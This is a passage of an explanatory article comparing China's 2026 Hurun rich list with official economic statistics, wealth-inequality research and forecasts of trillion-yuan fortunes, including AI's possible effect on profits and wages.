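| Retail sales of consumer goods | +1.1% | +0.4% |
| Investment in property | −20.6% | −21.6% (January–October) |

Growth was 4.5% in the third quarter, slightly up from 4.3% in the second. The government's target for the year is 4.5% to 5%.

### Where the list and the statistics agree

The statistics match the list well for chips, robots and property, and they also match some smaller movements. Pork cost 8.6% less in October than a year earlier, which fits the losses of the couple behind the pig-farming company Muyuan. 经济日报's *10月份主要指标显示——经济运行总体平稳向新向优* (2026) reports that Chinese yards built 35.6% more civilian steel ships that month, which fits the large gain at Hengli.

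Hoogewerf counted traditional manufacturing among the losers, but manufacturing as a whole grew 5.7% in the first nine months. Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026) reports the bureau's preliminary estimate that "new growth drivers" such as advanced manufacturing contributed more than 40% of economic growth. Everything else contributed less than 2.8 of the 4.6 percentage points. Most of the slower industries were still growing, even though most people on the rich list outside the favoured industries lost money or gained none.

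Retail sales of services rose 5.0% in the first nine months, much faster than sales of goods. The best-known losers on the list sell goods such as drinks, toys and phones, so their losses are weak evidence about spending on travel or entertainment.

The bureau describes a different divide, between strong supply and weak demand. Chinese factories were producing much more, but people and companies in China were not buying much more. Investment in buildings, equipment and other fixed assets fell 7.2%, or about 2.6 trillion yuan. Exports rose quickly, but imports rose faster, and the trade surplus grew by only about 0.2 trillion yuan. These figures make it hard to see where 4.6% growth came from. They don't cover all spending, and the investment figure differs from the one in GDP, so they don't prove the growth rate wrong, but they do suggest that Chinese demand was weaker than that rate implies.

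Property developers did worse than total home sales suggest. The floor area of new buildings sold fell 13.2%, but the area of existing homes sold rose 10.7% and exceeded that of new homes, so the combined total fell only about 2%. The average price of new property (sales revenue divided by floor area) was about 9,500 yuan per square metre, down roughly 1%. This average is a poor guide to what a typical home is worth because it also changes when more of the sales happen in expensive cities.

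Unemployment was high only among the young. Cheng (2026) reported in *China’s Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* that the urban unemployment rate for 16- to 24-year-olds who were not students was 18.9% in August, equalling the highest rate since the bureau changed its method in 2024. The bureau blamed the yearly arrival of new graduates and expected the rate to fall. It fell to 18% in September and, according to 钛媒体's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026), to 17.2% in October. The rate for people aged 30 to 59 stayed at 3.9%.

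### Why fortunes can grow without output or wages

GDP measures what a country produces in a given period. A rise in the price of existing shares is not production, so Zhang's 200 billion yuan gain added nothing to China's GDP. Share prices depend on the profits investors expect over many years, while wages depend more on how many workers employers need now. If investors decide that AI will make ByteDance far more profitable in 2032, Zhang becomes richer at once, even if nobody else in China earns more in 2026.

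ByteDance earns over 30% of its revenue abroad, and much of that activity counts towards other countries' GDP. Nongfu Spring's sales grew while its founder's fortune shrank.

The combined wealth on the 2026 list rose 7%, close to the growth of China's economy. China's output for the first nine months was 5.7 trillion yuan higher than a year earlier, an increase of about 5.6% before adjusting for inflation. The wealth on the list had grown 42% the year before.

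### Thirty-two trillion yuan and everyone else's wealth

China's total household wealth is much less certain than its GDP. *Capital Accumulation, Private Property and Rising Inequality in China, 1978-2015* (Piketty, Yang and Zucman, 2017) estimates that the average adult on the mainland had 282,000 yuan of wealth in 2015. Multiplied by about 1.065 billion adults, that is 300 trillion yuan.

The economy has roughly doubled in yuan since then. If private wealth had kept pace, it would be about 600 trillion yuan in 2026. The real figure is probably lower, perhaps 500 trillion, because the property market has been weak for years. Hurun's 32 trillion includes Hong Kong and Taiwan. If mainland residents have the same share of that wealth as of the names on the list (84%), they own about 27 trillion. Their 1,282 entries would then account for around 5% of all private wealth on the mainland.

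The Hurun list shows a remarkable concentration of wealth, but only at the very top. It doesn't cover incomes or show whether families in the middle moved closer to those at the bottom. In the first nine months of 2026, average disposable income rose 6.3% in the countryside and 4.5% in the cities. City dwellers still had 2.39 times as much as rural residents, but that ratio fell slightly while the largest fortune reached a record.

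Hurun mostly values company shares, which few people own much of. Most Chinese families have most of their money in their homes, so a year when chip shares rise and house prices fall makes the rich richer and many other people poorer. Piketty and colleagues estimate that in 2015 private Chinese owners held only about 30% of the equity in Chinese companies, while the government held about 60% and foreigners 10%.

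### How economists used Hurun's list

Household surveys tend to miss billionaires, who are few and may not respond. Piketty and colleagues therefore combined surveys from 1995, 2002, 2010 and 2012 with Hurun's lists for 2001 to 2016. They used the surveys for most of the population and the lists for the very richest. They used a mathematical curve to estimate the wealth of people who were richer than those the surveys covered but not rich enough for Hurun's lists.

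The simplest such curve is the Pareto distribution, in which the number of people richer than some amount *w* is:

number of people = k × w^(−a)

Here k sets the overall number and a sets how quickly it falls. On the 2026 list, for example, the average fortune is about 21 billion yuan, 4.2 times the cut-off. In a Pareto distribution that ratio equals a ÷ (a − 1), so a is about 1.3 and each doubling of the threshold leaves about 40% of the people. Extended below the cut-off, the curve predicts about 12,600 entries with more than 1 billion yuan each.

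Real fortunes don't follow one such curve exactly. In 2021 Hurun counted 1,465 people above 5 billion yuan. The same value of a predicts about 4,900 above 2 billion, but Hurun found 2,918. It may have missed many of the less prominent rich, or there may have been fewer of them than the formula predicts. Piketty and colleagues used a more flexible version, in which a can change along the curve, but it still depends on Hurun's count near the cut-off.

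"Capital Accumulation, Private Property, and Rising Inequality in China, 1978–2015" found that the richest 10% of Chinese adults owned 67% of the country's private wealth in 2015, up from 40% in 1995. The figure for the United States was 72% and for France 50%. The richest 0.001% of Chinese adults, 10,653 people, owned 5.8%, about as much as the poorest 531 million.

Errors in rich lists affect the estimated share of those 10,653 people much more than that of the top 10%. If the 10,653 had only half as much wealth as estimated, their share would fall to about 3%, but the top 10% would still own 66%. The top 10%'s share probably depends more on the choice of survey. Piketty and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used different surveys. One put the top 10%'s share at 64.2% in 2010, and the other put it at 48.4% in 2013.

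Piketty and colleagues called their results provisional. They left out Hong Kong, Macau and money hidden abroad, so the true concentration could be higher.

### The newest estimates

The richest 10% in China own nearly 68% of the country's wealth, the middle 40% about 26% and the bottom half just over 6%, according to a summary of the *World Inequality Report 2026* by the data-graphics site Voronoi. The top 10% also receive about 43% of income. Wealth is more concentrated in China than in Japan, where the top 10% own 59%, but slightly less than in Mexico, where they own 71%, according to the World Inequality Lab's report itself.

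The top 10%'s share of wealth has hardly changed since 2015, when it was 67%, but the estimates rest on too little data to conclude that inequality has stopped growing. The World Inequality Database's *New Data, Revised Methods* (2026) calls the database's wealth estimates "unsatisfactory" because its researchers lack access to surveys and tax records. Our World in Data's *Wealth share of the richest 1%* (2026) explains that for some countries and years, the researchers extrapolate from other years or model the figures on other countries.

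The series also ends in 2024, so it can't show how AI affected the distribution of wealth in the two years when Zhang's fortune nearly doubled.

### Profits, wages and AI

AI could make owners richer at workers' expense if companies replaced staff with software and kept the savings as profit. But competition might force companies to pass the savings on to customers through lower prices, or they might spend the savings on chips and electricity. Economists look for the net effect in the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers.

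In China, industrial companies' profits rose 15.7% in the first eight months of 2026, while wage income per person rose 5.3% in the first nine. This gap is consistent with an effect from AI but is weak evidence of one. The profit figure includes chipmakers but not ByteDance, which is a service company. Factory prices also rose 5% in the year to September, which can raise profits even in industries that make little use of AI.

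Wages also nearly kept pace with the economy's output, which rose 5.6% before adjusting for inflation. If AI was shifting income from workers to owners, the shift was still too small to show in the national totals. Unemployment averaged 5.2% in the first ten months, the same as a year earlier. Young people may be an exception, since companies could hire fewer graduates without dismissing anyone, but the bureau's figures don't separate the effects of AI from those of weak demand.

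Income surveys are bad at detecting gains at the top. Households' income from property, which includes interest, dividends and rent, rose just 1.6%, but that excludes gains on unsold shares and profits that companies keep. Piketty and colleagues tried to correct for some of this. The top 1% received 6.5% of income in the 2015 surveys, 11.5% after correcting with tax data, and 14% after also adding retained profits and other untaxed income. Growth in Zhang's fortune could greatly increase wealth inequality and hardly appear in income statistics.

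ByteDance is not a clear example of capital gaining from AI, because its profit had not risen by mid-2026 and it was paying some of its AI staff in shares, which made them owners as well as workers.

### Proof of innovation, or gains for a few?

Hurun said the many business leaders in AI, chips, robotics and new drugs reflected the vitality of Chinese entrepreneurship. The state-run newspaper Global Times took a similar view, quoting Bian Yongzu, a magazine editor, as saying that these industries had formed "a virtuous cycle from technological breakthroughs to commercial returns". It cited the growth in high-technology output and a 99.1% rise in chip exports as evidence.

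The production figures, including a 29% rise in robot output, are good evidence that the boom involves more than share prices. The rise in chip exports is less impressive than it looks, because memory prices rose sharply and exporters earned more for each chip. Bian's "commercial returns" are also easier to find among hardware suppliers than among AI developers.

巴 reported that 98 people under 40 on the list were second-generation heirs. The All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce expects private businesses to pass 84 trillion yuan to the next generation over 30 years. That is more than two and a half times the total wealth on the 2026 list, so inheritance may eventually have more effect than AI on who is rich in China.

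Critics emphasise how few people have gained. The Asia Society's *Can Beijing Contain Public Frustration over High Inequality*, an outlook for 2026, compares the number of Chinese billionaires with the more than 200 million people in insecure gig work. It also cites national surveys in which most people attributed inequality to individual failings before 2014, but to unequal opportunity, corruption and a stagnant economy by 2023.

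Households were cautious with their money. Total savings rose 50% between 2021 and 2024, and small-business owners told the Associated Press in 2026 that customers were cutting back. Payments in shops and other physical premises grew 2.6% in the third quarter, while the value of contracts for computing, data and network projects grew 34.2%, according to Xinhua's *High-frequency data points to China's improving economic momentum in Q3* (2026). These two growth rates are better evidence for the two-speed description than most of the rich list is.

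Still, the criticism can be overstated, because ordinary households received part of the growth. Average disposable income rose 4.4% after inflation, almost as fast as the economy. That average may include people who lost income, but they can't be identified from the list either. The Asia Society itself thought mass unrest was unlikely and expected investment in AI and other technology to partly offset stagnation elsewhere. It treated youth unemployment well above 20% as a warning sign, and the rate had not reached that level by October.

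Both readings can be right, because innovation can be real while its gains go mainly to shareholders. The list is better evidence of who owned the successful companies than of how much the rest of the country benefited from them.

### Support for AI, and limited redistribution

Fortune reported that government support has helped AI and electric vehicles thrive. Investment has also shifted towards such industries. In the first ten months of 2026, investment rose 4.0% in high-technology industries and 20.5% in information services, while overall investment fell 8.1%. Companies made some of these investments for their own reasons, so the figures don't measure how much the government contributed.

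Government policy concentrates on jobs. In July the government released a plan for 2026 to 2030 that aims to help 25 million unemployed city workers find new jobs and to assist another 6.5 million people who have particular difficulty finding work. The government is also trying to adapt the labour market to AI, to create jobs and to deal with AI's effects on existing ones, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). The bureau's spokesman, Fu Linghui, promised to do more to raise incomes.

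An earlier measure shows why even modest redistribution is difficult. From September 2025 the government required all businesses to contribute to workers' benefits. The rule was meant to help employees, but many people feared the cost would force small companies to close or lay off staff. A company like ByteDance could afford the contributions far more easily than a restaurant whose customers were cutting back.

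None of these measures takes much from the people on Hurun's list. President Xi Jinping has long promoted "common prosperity", a slogan for sharing wealth more widely, but has also said he is wary of "welfarism". The Asia Society therefore expected no large expansion of social security. Because the government owns so much of Chinese business, it has an unusual alternative to taxing the rich, which is to spend more of the profits of state-owned companies on pensions or health care. This would do little to share the gains from ByteDance or DeepSeek, which are private.

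### Three trillionaires in five years?

Hurun expects China to have three people with a trillion yuan each (about $150 billion) within five years, and ten within ten. The growth each leading candidate would need follows from the 2026 fortunes:

| Person | Fortune in 2026 | Yearly growth needed to reach 1 trillion yuan by 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Yiming | 670 billion yuan | 8% |
| Zhong Shanshan | 410 billion yuan | 20% |
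| Robin Zeng | 385 billion yuan | 21% |
| Ma Huateng | 346 billion yuan | 24% |
| Liang Wenfeng | 280 billion yuan | 29% |
| Chen Tianshi | 205 billion yuan | 37% |

A trillion-yuan fortune by 2031 is quite plausible. The largest fortune on the list grew by about 11% a year between 2021 and 2026, from roughly 390 billion yuan, and Zhang's could grow more slowly than that and still reach a trillion. If ByteDance's buyback price is the right valuation, he starts from 540 billion yuan and needs growth of 13% a year.

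Three trillion-yuan fortunes are much more doubtful. The second-largest fortune grew by less than 4% a year over the same period, from about 340 billion to 410 billion yuan. At that rate it would take more than 20 years to reach a trillion. The best argument for Hurun's forecast is that individual fortunes, such as Lei Jun's, move far more than these averages. Because there are many such fortunes, two more people could pass a trillion, at least temporarily.

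For the ten-year forecast to come true, the tenth-largest fortune would have to grow from 205 billion yuan to a trillion, or 17% a year. The top ten together had about 3.4 trillion yuan in 2026, 11% of the list's total. They would then have at least 10 trillion. If their share stayed at 11%, the whole list would have to grow to more than 90 trillion. If the list grew only as fast as the economy did in 2026, it would reach about 55 trillion, and the top ten would own at least 18% of it.
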